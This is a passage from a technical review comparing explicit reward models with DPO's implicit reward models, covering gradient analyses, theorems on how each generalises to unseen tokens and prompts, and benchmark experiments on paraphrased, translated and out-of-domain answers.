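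The explicit form succeeds in this example because the vectors place "certainly" near "yes" and "nope" near "no". If the network had placed "certainly" on the other side, at (−0.5, 0.3), the training step would have lowered that answer's explicit reward by 1. The explicit form relies on whatever similarities the network already encodes, good or bad.

The two forms also treat close pairs differently. If two long answers are identical except for their last token, the terms for the shared part cancel in the implicit update, leaving only the last position. There, the step moves the rows of the two differing tokens by equal and opposite amounts, however similar the answers are. A pair ending in "12" and "13" can therefore produce as large a step as one ending in "yes" and "no". The implicit form avoids the vanishing updates that Xie and colleagues described, but the step directly teaches the model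 to prefer one number to another in similar contexts.

Longer answers are harder to predict because hundreds of terms add up. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) derived a similar double sum to explain why DPO can make chosen answers less probable. They found that the coefficients in the part that governs the chosen answer's own probability were mostly positive, for three models and two preference datasets. They wrote that the typical signs for other answers are difficult to assess. The formula gives competing words negative coefficients, but experiments are needed to determine whether these outweigh the positive ones in a full paraphrase.

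### Hidden representations mostly point the same way

Every term in the implicit update is a coefficient times an inner product of two hidden representations, so its sign depends on the signs of both. The inner products are rarely negative, because language models tend to place their hidden representations in a narrow cone, where even unrelated texts have vectors at small angles to one another. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) traces this observation to work from 2018 and 2019 and notes that the pattern may be inherent to self-attention, the mechanism that combines information from different tokens.

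Ren and colleagues checked for the cone in recent models. They took ten examples from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and ten from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. They compared about 5,000 pairs of hidden representations, each with one from GSM8K and one from MMLU. The similarities were mostly positive in Qwen models of several sizes and in Llama, Mistral and OLMoE models. Razin, Malladi and colleagues had found the same on preference data. With Llama-3-8B and the UltraFeedback dataset, more than 99% of the inner products between hidden representations of different answers were positive.

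*All Bark and No Bite* (2021) concludes that the cone isn't a property of the whole space. It found that a few outlier dimensions dominate the usual similarity measure. In two layers of XLNet, a single dimension accounted for more than 99% of the expected similarity between random tokens. This matters when using the angle between two vectors to judge how similar two texts are, but less for the sign of the update, because one very large shared entry makes an inner product positive just as many small ones do.

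When the inner products are positive, ρ determines the sign of each term in the implicit update. Ren and colleagues similarly conclude that, in fine-tuning generally, the overlap between hidden representations mainly affects the size of an interaction, while the token forces have more influence on its direction. Similar contexts therefore don't prevent a paraphrase from losing reward. If two words compete and ρ is negative, a larger inner product between their contexts makes the reward fall further.

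An extreme case makes the role of wording clearer. If every inner product had the same value c, the double sums would factor, and the update would become

Δr(x′, y′) ≈ η · g · β² · c · F(y′) · [F(y⁺) − F(y⁻)]

where F(y) is the sum of the token forces in answer y. Each entry of F(y) is the number of times a token appears in the answer minus the number of times the model expected it to appear. The update would then amount to comparing word counts, corrected for how predictable each word was. Real inner products vary with context, so actual updates are more discriminating, but the closer the representations lie to one another, the closer the implicit form comes to this limit.

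The cone has no such effect on the explicit form, because the explicit update uses the difference between two representations, which cancels whatever all the answers share. If we add a third coordinate of 10 to all four vectors in the example, "yes" becomes (1, 0, 10) and "no" becomes (−1, 0, 10). Every inner product is now positive, and every pair has a cosine similarity of at least 0.98. But the chosen representation minus the rejected one is (2, 0, 0), so the four explicit changes are the same as before.

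### What changes when the whole network trains

When the whole network trains, a step also changes the hidden representations. Razin and colleagues note that both updates then keep the terms above but gain others, which are harder to interpret because they depend on the network's architecture.

In the explicit form, the additional terms come from moving the chosen answer's representation along u and the rejected answer's in the opposite direction. This also moves an unseen answer's representation, by an amount that depends on how the network's layers process the three answers. In the implicit form, the additional terms connect different tokens, which the frozen version cannot do.

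Razin, Malladi and colleagues show how this happens in a simplified model that treats each hidden representation as a set of freely trainable numbers. For a single prompt with one-token answers, a step moves h in the direction U_yes − U_no, the difference between two rows of the unembedding matrix. Every token whose row points in a similar direction gains reward. If the rows for the four words were the vectors from the explicit example, the reward of "certainly" would rise by 3.4 relative to that of "nope", here in units of η · g · β². Freezing the network removes this effect.

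The connection doesn't always follow meaning. The difference between the rows for two similar words, such as "No" and "Never", leaves out much of what they have in common, so it may point towards words that are unrelated to the chosen one or even opposite in meaning.

Ren and colleagues split the effect of a fine-tuning step on a real network into the same two parts, one from the unembedding matrix and one from the layers beneath it. They used estimates of each part to match English test questions with their Chinese, French, Korean and Spanish translations, retrieving the four translated examples with the highest predicted influence for each question. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, they retrieved 49% of the correct translations for MMLU and 45% for GSM8K using the estimate for the unembedding matrix alone. Adding the estimate for the layers beneath it raised these figures to 63% and 60%. The part left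 out when those layers are frozen therefore carries information about meaning that is shared across languages.

This result is less informative about whether a step raises or lowers the probability of the translated text. At the start of fine-tuning, the estimate for the deeper layers had roughly the right size but often the wrong sign. After about 100 updates, the sign was correct much more often.

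Razin and colleagues argue that the additional terms do not cancel the mechanism they found with a frozen network. In their experiments they trained all the parameters, and the results still closely matched the predictions of the frozen analysis. This evidence is indirect because they inferred the net effect of the additional terms from the final rankings and did not measure the terms themselves. They list the fixed representations among the limitations of their theory.

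## What can be proved about how the two forms generalise?

Holding the hidden representations fixed limits the theory but makes it possible to follow training to its end. Razin and colleagues did this in a theorem about test answers whose tokens never appear as answers in training.

### A theorem about unseen tokens

The theorem rests on three assumptions: the hidden representations are fixed, as in the one-step analysis; every training answer is a single token; and both forms can rank all the training pairs correctly. The test prompts can be any text, but each test answer must be a single token that never appears as an answer in the training pairs.

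Both reward models train by gradient descent with a sufficiently small step size. Razin and colleagues proved that, whatever the starting weights:

- both training losses approach zero, and both forms reach perfect accuracy on the training pairs;
- the implicit reward model has an accuracy of exactly 0.5 on the test pairs at every step of training;
- from some step onwards, the explicit reward model correctly ranks every test pair that the max-margin solution ranks correctly.

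The max-margin solution here is the shortest vector u that gives every training pair a lead of at least 1.

The proof treats both forms as logistic regressions on different inputs. For the explicit form, the input for a training pair is h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻), a vector of D numbers. For the implicit form, both one-token answers follow the same context x, so they have the same softmax normalising sum, which cancels when we subtract one reward from the other. What remains of the reward difference is

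β · (U_{y⁺} − U_{y⁻}) · h(x)

minus the same expression with the starting weights. The input is therefore a table with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The chosen token's row contains β · h(x), the rejected token's row contains −β · h(x), and all the other rows are zero. With 50,000 tokens and D = 2,000, the table has 100 million entries, of which at most 4,000 are not zero.

The explicit input comes from representations that the network computes after processing the answer, so it can reflect what the answer means. In the implicit input, h(x) comes from the prompt alone and the answer only determines which row h(x) goes in, so the rows for "yes" and "certainly" are as separate as the rows for "yes" and "no".

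A token that never appears as a training answer has a row of zeros in every input, so its row of U gets no gradient and does not change. The reward difference between two such tokens therefore stays at zero, which gives an accuracy of 0.5. For the explicit form, the proof applies the max-margin theorem of Soudry and colleagues to the vector u.

This is a result about implicit bias in the strict sense. The training loss doesn't depend on the rows for unseen tokens, so any values for them fit the data equally well, including values that would rank every test pair correctly. Gradient descent leaves these rows at their initial values. A larger training set wouldn't help unless it contained the missing tokens. Adam also doesn't change a weight whose gradient is always zero, so without weight decay the implicit half of the theorem holds for Adam too. The explicit half may not hold for other optimisers,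 since they may lead to a different separating vector.

The result for the explicit reward model also depends on how the network represents the answers. In the earlier example with four one-word answers, the max-margin solution after training on "yes" over "no" is (0.5, 0), which gives "certainly" a reward of 0.45 and "nope" −0.4. If the representations of "certainly" and "nope" were swapped, the explicit reward model would rank them wrongly and do worse than the implicit model, which ties them.

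Razin and colleagues checked this condition on paraphrased answers that agreed or disagreed with a statement. The max-margin solution ranked all of these pairs correctly with representations from instruction-tuned models, and roughly 97% with those from base models. The theorem doesn't limit how many steps the explicit form needs. Because the direction of u converges only logarithmically, the explicit form could take impractically long to correctly rank a pair that the max-margin solution ranks by a narrow margin.

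### Why the implicit form can still handle new prompts

Im and Li (2024) proved in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO* that an implicit reward model can rank answers to new prompts correctly with high probability, which looks like the opposite conclusion. A later version of the paper appeared as *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (2025).

Their proof also starts from one-token answers and fixed representations. Each training pair changes the reward margin of a new pair at a rate proportional to

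β² · g · s · (h(x′) · h(x))

where x′ is the new prompt, x is the training prompt, and g is again the current probability of the wrong choice. The factor s measures how far the two pairs share their answers. It is the inner product of two lists, each with 1 for the pair's chosen token, −1 for its rejected token and 0 for every other token. If the training pair prefers "yes" to "no", s takes these values:

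| Chosen answer in the new pair | Rejected answer in the new pair | s |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 2 |
| yes | nope | 1 |
| certainly | nope | 0 |
| no | certainly | −1 |
| no | yes | −2 |

If s is zero for every training pair, the new margin does not change during training, which is what Razin and colleagues' theorem says about the implicit form. Im and Li instead studied data in which the same answers recur. In their example, each prompt asks whether a statement is something the model would say, and the answers are "yes" and "no". For a risk-averse persona, the chosen answer is "yes" after a cautious statement and "no" after a reckless one.

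Suppose cautious statements have the representation b + c and reckless ones b − c, where b is common to all prompts and c is a vector of length 1 at right angles to b. For a new cautious statement, a cautious training example has s = 2 and an inner product of |b|² + 1, while a reckless one has s = −2 and an inner product of |b|² − 1. Multiplying s by the inner product gives contributions of 2|b|² + 2 and 2 − 2|b|², which add up to 4 whatever the size of b. With balanced data, the margin therefore starts to grow in the right direction. This holds even if the new statement is worded quite differently from the training statements, as long as the network places it near the other cautious ones.

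The implicit form thus also generalises through hidden representations, but it uses those of the prompt. It can correctly favour "yes" in a new situation, but with a frozen network, what it has learned about "yes" cannot transfer to "certainly".

Im and Li's theorem covers K concepts, such as risk aversion, each with one cluster of prompts that fit the concept and one of prompts that don't. The chosen and rejected answers are the same throughout a cluster. The clusters must be tight, the concepts must lie in perpendicular directions, and different concepts must not share answers too often. With Q training prompts per cluster, the simplified bound in the 2024 version limits the error on new prompts to

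2KQ² · exp(−Q^(1/4)/6)

This holds with high probability after a limited amount of training, when the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. The training time needed is proportional to K.

The numerical bound is extremely loose. Even for one concept, it falls below 1 only when Q exceeds about 5 billion, although Im and Li also derived a tighter version. The theorem also requires b to be at most half as long as c, which implies a cosine similarity of at most 0.2 between prompts about different concepts, but Im and Li found that this similarity was high in the language model Llama-2-7B. Their experiments support the predicted trend. When they trained every parameter of a Llama-2 model on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 personas, the margins on both training and test prompts grew more slowly with more personas.

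Im and Li's theorem is mainly about sample size and training time. They didn't analyse an explicit reward model, so it doesn't show which form needs less data. Their theorem is compatible with Razin and colleagues' because it concerns new prompts with familiar answers, while Razin and colleagues' concerns new answers.

Razin and colleagues consider new answers the more realistic case, which is true of open-ended chat, where a long answer almost never recurs word for word. But nearly all of its tokens will have occurred in training, so neither theorem describes this case directly. Im and Li derived an equation for longer answers, with a sum over token positions like the one in the one-step analysis, but they didn't use it to prove a guarantee. Their one-token theorem is closer to tasks with a fixed set of answers, such as labelling a message safe or unsafe.

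### When only a few features matter

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) analyses how many comparisons each form needs to recover the true reward. In its constructed task, each answer is a token a followed by a token b. The true reward depends on only k of the d features of a, plus one feature of a and b together. The explicit reward model is a linear function of all these features. The language model behind the implicit reward model feeds the same features into a softmax that adjusts the reference model's probabilities. Both have the same number of weights and can express the true reward.

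The implicit form loses the advantage of having few relevant features. To see why, write ψ(a, b) for the feature of the two tokens together. With the correct weight on this feature and β set to 1, the second token contributes

log[π(b|a)/π_ref(b|a)] = ψ(a, b) − V(a)

to the implicit reward. V(a) is the logarithm of the average of exp(ψ(a, b)) over second tokens drawn from the reference model after a. It comes from the softmax's normalising sum and isn't part of the true reward, so the weights for the first token have to add it back. But V(a) depends on how the reference model tends to continue after a, which may involve all d features. Weights that are zero in the true reward then become non-zero in the language model.

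Shi and colleagues measured the error as the squared difference between the true and learned reward gaps, averaged over the training pairs. They assumed the weight on ψ(a, b) was known. Once the number of comparisons, n, is at least of order d² (ignoring logarithmic factors), no estimation method can bring the implicit form's error below order d/n. The explicit form can reach about k · log(d)/n if the method allows at most k non-zero weights. For d = 1,000 and k = 10, k · log(d) is about 69, so the explicit form needs roughly 14 times fewer comparisons for the same error, ignoring constants.

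This result is about sample size. The lower bound applies to every estimation method, so it doesn't depend on which solution gradient descent finds. But the explicit form's advantage comes from a sparsity constraint that the method imposes. Ordinary reward model training has no such constraint, and the L2 bias of gradient descent on a linear layer doesn't favour sparse weights. With d unrestricted weights, an explicit reward model would usually have an error of order d/n too.

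Finding the best k features also requires searching through an enormous number of combinations. Shi and colleagues therefore analysed a faster method that penalises the L1 norm and has an error of at most about the square root of k · log(d)/n. Once n reaches d², however, this guarantee is no better than d/n, apart from constants, so the proven separation relies on the slow search through combinations.

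The gain also depends on how sparse real rewards are. Shi and colleagues cite work by Yao and colleagues in which an effective reward model used between 4.2% and 7.5% of the frozen features available to it. With 4,096 features, the formula gives a saving by a factor of about 1.6 to 2.9, again ignoring constants. The lower bound for the implicit form would apply only with about 17 million comparisons or more.

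Razin and colleagues object that the construction uses nonstandard reward models and an estimation method tailored to one particular true reward. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their estimators are tailored to the task, but argue that the underlying problem is general. The normalising term does appear in any language model that writes more than one token, but the theorem covers only two-token answers and doesn't show how much the term hurts ordinary training. The theorem also leaves out the mechanism behind the unseen-token result, because its language model uses the same weights for every token instead of a separate row for each.

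Shi and colleagues also trained both forms on between 1,000 and 9,000 safety comparisons, starting from the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model. All the models reached at least 85% accuracy on their training data. The explicit form did better than the other on unseen data as the number of comparisons fell. This matches the predicted direction, but they report no sparsity constraint in these runs, so the result doesn't show that sparsity caused the gap.

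### Can the implicit form memorise more?

Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, offer an explanation based on capacity, the range of functions that a model can fit. They consider a finite class of F possible preference functions that includes the true one, and choose the function that gives n observed comparisons the highest likelihood. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average error on new comparisons from the same source is at most

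2 · log(F/δ)/n

where the error is the squared Hellinger distance, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The bound grows with the logarithm of the class size, so a more flexible form may need more data.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the implicit class is larger because its output layer has more weights. In Pythia-1.4B, an open language model, the explicit form's output layer has 2,048 weights, while the implicit form's output layer, the unembedding matrix, has about 103 million. But if the whole network is trained, both forms also have about 1.3 billion other trainable weights, so the implicit total is only about 8% larger. The theorem also gives only an upper bound on error, so a looser bound doesn't prove that the error is larger. Zhang and colleagues present the bound as a guide to how error scales with class size.

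They therefore tested capacity directly by training Pythia-1.4B on pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, with the winner of each training pair chosen at random. A reward model can then reduce its training loss only by memorising individual pairs. The validation pairs kept their original labels. They trained both forms from the same fine-tuned checkpoint for three passes over the data, with batches of 64 pairs and a learning rate of 0.00001.

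The implicit form's training loss fell close to zero, while its loss on the validation pairs rose. The explicit form's loss stayed near that of random guessing on both the training and validation pairs. Zhang and colleagues found this for every β they tried, from 0.05 to 0.2 for the implicit form and from 0.05 to 1 for the explicit form, whose reward they also multiplied by β.

Zhang and colleagues don't say whether they froze the network beneath the output layer, which affects what the test shows about capacity. If they did, the explicit form had only 2,048 adjustable weights. A classical counting argument shows that a linear rule with that many weights can typically match random labels on no more than about 4,096 pairs. The test would then confirm that a small linear layer has limited capacity, but this wouldn't apply to reward models trained in the usual way.

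If the whole network was trained, limited capacity is an unlikely explanation, since a network of this size should be able to fit random labels. The explicit form may have needed more training. Zhang and colleagues used 4,700 training prompts in their main experiments on HH-RLHF. With one pair per prompt, three passes over that many prompts would be only about 220 updates.

The two forms can learn at different speeds even with the same learning rate and similar values of β. The implicit reward is a sum over possibly hundreds of tokens, so a small change in the weights can change it a lot. In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained explicit reward models at the same learning rate for just one pass, and these did learn from meaningful labels. The explicit form may therefore learn patterns shared by many pairs much faster than it memorises individual pairs. That would be a difference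 in implicit bias, even if both forms could eventually memorise everything.

Memorising random labels also doesn't imply poor generalisation from real ones. *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017), the source of the random-label test, showed that image classifiers can fit random labels perfectly and still classify new images well after training on correct labels. To separate capacity from learning speed, one could train every weight of the explicit form on the random labels for much longer and at several learning rates. If its training loss still didn't fall, the explanation that it lacks the capacity to fit them would be much stronger.

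## What do experiments on matched models show?

The theorems about the two forms cover answers of one or two tokens, and most hold the network fixed. But developers usually train the whole network, and their reward models score answers hundreds of tokens long. Only experiments can show whether the explicit form still ranks unseen answers better under those conditions, and by how much.

### Early signs of a gap

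The first evidence came from public benchmarks. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) scored more than 80 reward models. Many were chat models trained with DPO, which makes them implicit reward models too. Part of the benchmark uses test sets from four older preference datasets. On these, the leading explicit models averaged 71% to 75% accuracy, while most of the leading DPO models averaged between 48% and 56%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

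These models differed in their starting language models and training data as well as in the form of the reward. Some of the explicit models had trained on the training portions of three of those four datasets. The explicit Starling models had not, and the larger of them still reached 71%. The DPO models also did well on other tests. On a set of trick questions, the DPO model Qwen1.5-14B-Chat scored 70% and the explicit model UltraRM-13b scored 59%.

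Later benchmarks give conflicting results. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested reward models on pairs in which the rejected answer contains a subtle error, such as "entanglement" instead of "superposition" in an explanation of Schrödinger's cat. They found that DPO models did better than explicit reward models trained on the same preference data. In *RMGAP*, an implicit reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B was 55.4% accurate and an explicit one with the same base was 68.0% accurate, but the two had learned from different data.

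In a more controlled comparison, Lin and colleagues trained both forms from three language models (Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B) on each of three preference datasets. They tested every reward model on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on pairs from five other datasets. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and training data, accuracy on the held-out pairs was 76.6% for the explicit form and 76.7% for the implicit form. On the other datasets, it was 66.3% for the explicit form and 63.5% for the implicit form. The explicit form was more accurate on the other datasets in all nine combinations, by between 1 and 5 percentage points.

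Moving to another dataset changes both the prompts and the answers, so Lin and colleagues also changed one at a time. To change the prompts, they trained the reward models on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles. To change the answers, they took prompts from the same source as in training but had a different language model write the answers. The explicit form did better in both tests. The news test doesn't completely isolate the effect of the prompts, because summaries of news articles also use different words from summaries of Reddit posts.

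Gemma-2B trained on Arena, a dataset of conversations rated by users, was an exception. Its implicit form was about 1 point more accurate on two of the five other datasets and also led on RewardBench, by 60.1% to 56.3%.

Lin and colleagues chose the training settings for each form separately, to maximise accuracy on familiar data. They trained the explicit models for one pass over the data, and the implicit ones for two passes at a fifth of the learning rate. This gave each form a fair chance, but the models therefore differed in their training as well as in their formula.

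### The same answer in other words

Razin and colleagues trained both forms with the same settings. Their simplest experiment used the prompts that ask whether a model agrees with a statement. They wrote four chosen answers that agree, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and four rejected answers that disagree, such as "My judgement: never". They trained on 80 prompts, each with a randomly assigned chosen and rejected answer, and tested on those prompts and 40 new ones. For testing, they also wrote paraphrases that agree ("My response would be certainly" or "absolutely") and disagree ("I lean toward not really" or "nope").

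The results are averages over four language models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, with three random seeds each:

| Answers | Prompts | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | training and new | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrased | training | 100% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrased | new | 100% | 1.9% |

New prompts did not affect either form, which fits Im and Li's proof that an implicit reward model can handle new prompts when the answers are familiar. But new wording had a large effect on the implicit form. Results were similar at other learning rates and values of β.

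An accuracy of 2% is worse than the 50% in the unseen-token theorem, where the rewards carry no information about which answer agrees with the statement. The rewards in this experiment ranked the two kinds of answer in the wrong order 98% of the time. The theorem predicts ties because training never changes the rows of the unembedding matrix for unseen tokens. In this experiment, the answers had several tokens, some of which had appeared in training, and training could change the whole network, so the rewards of the paraphrases could change too, and they changed in the wrong direction.

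The first words of the answers suggest a reason. Two of the four rejected training answers begin with "My", and none of the chosen ones do. Both paraphrases that express agreement also begin with "My", while those that express disagreement begin with "I", which never opens a training answer. An implicit reward model that learns to lower the probability of "My" as the first word will therefore rank every paraphrased pair backwards. Under the one-step analysis, this penalty should carry over strongly to the paraphrases, because matching tokens have a positive coefficient and the first word of every answer to a prompt follows the same context. Competition between near-synonyms such as "yes" and "certainly" may also have contributed. Razin and colleagues didn't separate these effects.

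If this explanation is right, the 2% figure depends on the choice of paraphrases. An agreeing paraphrase beginning with "In my opinion" might have scored well for an equally superficial reason. The experiment is still good evidence that the implicit form learned from wording, because the explicit models trained on the same misleading first word and still ranked every paraphrase correctly.

### Six models on real preference data

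Razin and colleagues then trained reward models on ordinary preference data, using six instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained some on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset in which GPT-4 judged the answers, and others on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, which contains solutions to mathematics problems. They trained all the weights for five passes over the data. Both forms fitted the training pairs about equally well, with an average accuracy above 99.3%.

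Each test set had 200 pairs. For the token-level shifts, GPT-4.1 rewrote the UltraFeedback test answers with as little overlap in wording as possible, or translated them into French or Spanish. The domain shifts used other kinds of task. These are the average accuracies after training on chat:

| Test set | Type of test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | in distribution | 75.2% | 64.6% |
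| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | token-level shift | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| UltraFeedback, French | token-level shift | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | token-level shift | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| RewardBench mathematics | domain shift | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| RewardMATH | domain shift | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| RewardBench code | domain shift | 75.4% | 83.0% |

On average, the explicit form scored higher under token-level shift (66.5% to 60.2%) and lower under domain shift (62.1% to 72.0%). Six language models and three random seeds gave 18 matched pairs of reward models. The explicit model was more accurate in all 18 pairs on both the original UltraFeedback test set and its paraphrases. On the French answers, it was more accurate in 13 pairs and less accurate in two. The other three were ties, which Razin and colleagues defined as differences within 1 point.

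The gap appears even on the original test set, where nobody altered the wording. Razin and colleagues argue that this is because an ordinary test set is already similar to a token-level shift. Its answers resemble the training answers in meaning and structure but are worded differently.

Paraphrasing lowered the explicit form's accuracy by 6.5 points and the implicit form's by 6.7. Translation into French lowered them by 10.7 and 3.0 points, so the table doesn't show that rewording harms the implicit form more. The explicit form remained more accurate because its initial accuracy was higher. The implicit form started closer to 50% and had less to lose, but in French it also lost a smaller share of its lead over guessing. These results are compatible with the one-step analysis, in which English and French contexts favour such different words that training on one may barely affect the other.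 Numbers, names and length also survive translation, so a reward model can still use them.

Paraphrasing may have made some of the preference labels wrong. If the original judge preferred an answer for its clear phrasing, GPT-4.1's rewrite could have removed that advantage. Razin and colleagues checked 40 of the paraphrases by hand and found that 39 kept the meaning, and GPT-5 mini flagged only 9 of all 400 as doubtful, but neither check tested whether the chosen answer was still the better one. Wrong labels may account for part of the drop in both forms, but they don't explain the gap between them, because both forms scored the same pairs.

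An accuracy measured on only 200 test pairs has a standard error of about 3 points, and the reported standard deviations reflect only variation across random seeds. The French gap of 2.9 points is therefore weak evidence, while the gaps of more than 10 points are much harder to attribute to chance.

### Mathematics reverses the order

The results were more extreme after training on mathematics. Both forms were about 97% accurate on held-out RewardMATH pairs. Razin and colleagues count the mathematics pairs from RewardBench as a token-level shift in this case, and on those pairs the explicit form was 98.8% accurate and the implicit form 51.5%. The explicit form was more accurate in all 18 comparisons.

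After chat training, the result on the same RewardBench pairs was the opposite, with the implicit form scoring 73.7% and the explicit form 51.3%. The difficulty of the mathematics can't explain both results, but the way the pairs were made might. According to Lambert and colleagues, the chosen solution in each pair is a human-written reference and the rejected one is a faulty solution by a language model. A reward model could tell them apart by style without checking the steps. It is therefore unclear whether the 98.8% reflects an understanding of the mathematics, a stylistic difference that RewardMATH also contains, or both.

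### Where the implicit form wins

After chat training, the implicit form led by an average of 9.9 points under domain shift. About three quarters of that lead came from the RewardBench mathematics pairs, where the implicit form won 14 of the 18 comparisons. The two forms were level on RewardMATH, the other mathematics test. The rest of the lead came from code, where the implicit form won 13 comparisons and lost none.

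Training on mathematics instead of chat gave these averages on the domain-shift tests:

| Test set | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 48.7% | 47.5% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 46.7% | 43.3% |
| UltraFeedback, French | 48.4% | 47.5% |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 48.5% | 46.2% |
| RewardBench code | 60.4% | 74.0% |

On the chat pairs, neither form did better than guessing, so their similar scores don't show that either is robust. On code, the implicit form again did better, winning 16 of the 18 comparisons. Code is the only domain in these experiments where it had the advantage after both kinds of training.

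Razin and colleagues leave these wins for future work to explain. For code, one possible explanation is that the correct and faulty programs are nearly identical. Lambert and colleagues note that they often differ in only one or two tokens. An explicit reward model has trouble separating such close pairs, while in the implicit form a single changed token affects the score directly. This would also fit the DPO models' good results on the subtle errors in RM-Bench. But no one has tested this idea, and it wouldn't explain the RewardBench mathematics result, where the two solutions come from different writers.

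The advantage may also depend on the training set. Lin and colleagues tested their Gemma-2B reward models on the reasoning section of RewardBench, which consists of the same kinds of mathematics and code pairs. After training on UltraFeedback, the explicit form scored 83.0% and the implicit form 71.7%, the reverse of what Razin and colleagues found. After training on Arena, the implicit form scored 73.6% and the explicit form 62.0%. Lin and colleagues used about 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs, while Razin and colleagues used 2,000 and made more passes over them. The number of pairs, the number of passes or the choice of language model may have affected the results.

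### Judging new answers against a known reward

In all these experiments, a person or a language model decided which answer was better, and some of those labels are surely wrong. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by training a "golden" reward model and treating its scores as the truth. They trained it from Mistral-7B on HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, and used it to relabel the training pairs. They then trained smaller reward models of both forms on the new labels, starting from Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters.

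A golden reward can also score answers that no person has seen. For each test prompt, Zhang and colleagues generated between 2 and 16 new answers and used each reward model to pick the best and the worst. The explicit form's picks matched the golden reward's more often for every number of answers. This test is closer to how developers use reward models, because the answers all come from one language model and may be very similar.

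Zhang and colleagues also compared each form's predicted probability that one answer beats another with the probability given by the golden reward. The explicit form came closer. This result is harder to interpret than the selection test, because their formula for the implicit probability in this comparison leaves out β, which was 0.05 in training. If they computed it that way, the implicit probabilities would be far too close to 0 or 1. The selection test avoids this problem because leaving out β doesn't change which answer ranks higher.

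The design may favour the explicit form, because the golden reward comes from a separate reward model that probably has an explicit form itself, and an explicit student may learn to match it more easily. Zhang and colleagues also used a language model's judgements as the ground truth, but in that test they compared the explicit form with other judges, not with the implicit form.

The implicit models may also have learned too little from the labels because of their training settings. Zhang and colleagues state that they used the same learning rate and batch size throughout, but their appendix lists a learning rate of 0.00001 for the explicit models and 0.000001 for the implicit ones. Each model made a single pass over data from about 4,700 prompts. With batches of 64 and one pair per prompt, the implicit models would have had only about 73 updates.

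### Training data and model size

The amount of training data may explain why the gap between the explicit and implicit forms varies between studies. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, Razin and colleagues found a gap of 10.6 points after training on 2,000 pairs. Lin and colleagues trained three language models on about 50 times as many pairs, and these averaged 80.5% in the explicit form and 78.8% in the implicit form, a gap of 1.7 points. A larger training set contains more of the words and phrases that appear in the test answers, so a reward model that relies on wording should be wrong less often. Shi and colleagues saw the same trend with GPT-2. But the two UltraFeedback experiments also used different language models and training settings. A direct test would train one model on increasing amounts of the same data.

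Larger language models might narrow the gap too. In the experiments of Lin and colleagues, the explicit form led by an average of 3.7 points on unfamiliar datasets with Gemma-2B and 1.4 points with Gemma-7B. But it led by 3.2 points with Mistral-7B, so size is not the only factor. Lambert and colleagues tested DPO models from the Tülu 2 series, all trained on the same data. On the older preference datasets, accuracy rose from 47.7% with 7 billion parameters to 52.8% with 70 billion. Even the largest model's accuracy was close to chance, but the study had no explicit model with the same training for comparison.

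Newer work hasn't settled the question of size. The models Zhang and colleagues compared in 2026 had at most 2.8 billion parameters, and the implicit reward model in RMGAP had 8 billion. No published comparison with matched training appears to go beyond 8 billion parameters, only slightly more than the 6 billion in InstructGPT's 2022 reward model.

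## Could something else explain the gap?

The matched experiments show that the two forms generalise differently, but reliance on wording is only one possible cause. An implicit reward model is also a language model that has to write answers. It scores an answer token by token instead of at the end, and it subtracts a reference model's score. It may also be unable to express the reward people have in mind. Any of these differences could lower its accuracy even without the mechanism Razin and colleagues describe.

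### Is recognising a good answer easier than writing one?

Checking a completed sudoku takes a minute, while solving one can take an hour. Researchers call this difference a generation-verification gap, and most computer scientists believe that many important problems have one. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, use it to explain why training a language model against an explicit reward model usually works better than DPO.

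One theorem seems to rule out the gap. It assumes that the explicit and implicit forms can express the same reward functions, and that training always finds the best fit. Under those assumptions, RLHF and direct training on the comparisons produce the same language model, whatever comparisons the dataset contains. If the reward includes a reference model, the proof also needs the language model to be flexible enough to express the best solution. Training a reward model first can't add information, because it learns from the same comparisons.

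Swamy and colleagues conclude that the two forms must differ in how hard their functions are to learn. An explicit reward model only has to recognise a good answer. An implicit one computes its score from a language model's probabilities, so every reward function it can express corresponds to a particular way of writing answers. If writing good answers takes a more complicated function than recognising them, the implicit form has to learn that more complicated function from the comparisons. Large networks trained by gradient descent tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, even when they are big enough to represent complicated ones, so the explicit form would generalise better from the same data. This is also an argument about implicit bias, but it attributes the gap to the complexity of the function instead of the wording of the answers.

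To test it, they trained reward models on comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, starting from Pythia language models. The explicit form predicted held-out choices best, followed by an implicit form without a reference model, and then the ordinary implicit form. The order was the same when they used the reward models for best-of-N sampling with large N.

They also found that a small explicit reward model could choose among a much larger language model's summaries nearly as well as a large reward model could. They take this as a sign that a simple function is enough to recognise a good summary. The result could also mean that the comparisons were too few or too noisy for a larger reward model to benefit from its size.

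### Checking without being able to write

Razin and colleagues proved that an implicit reward model can recognise correct answers without learning to write them. Their theorem concerns tasks in which every answer is either correct or incorrect. They call a reward model a verifier with margin δ if it scores every correct answer at least δ higher than every incorrect answer to the same prompt.

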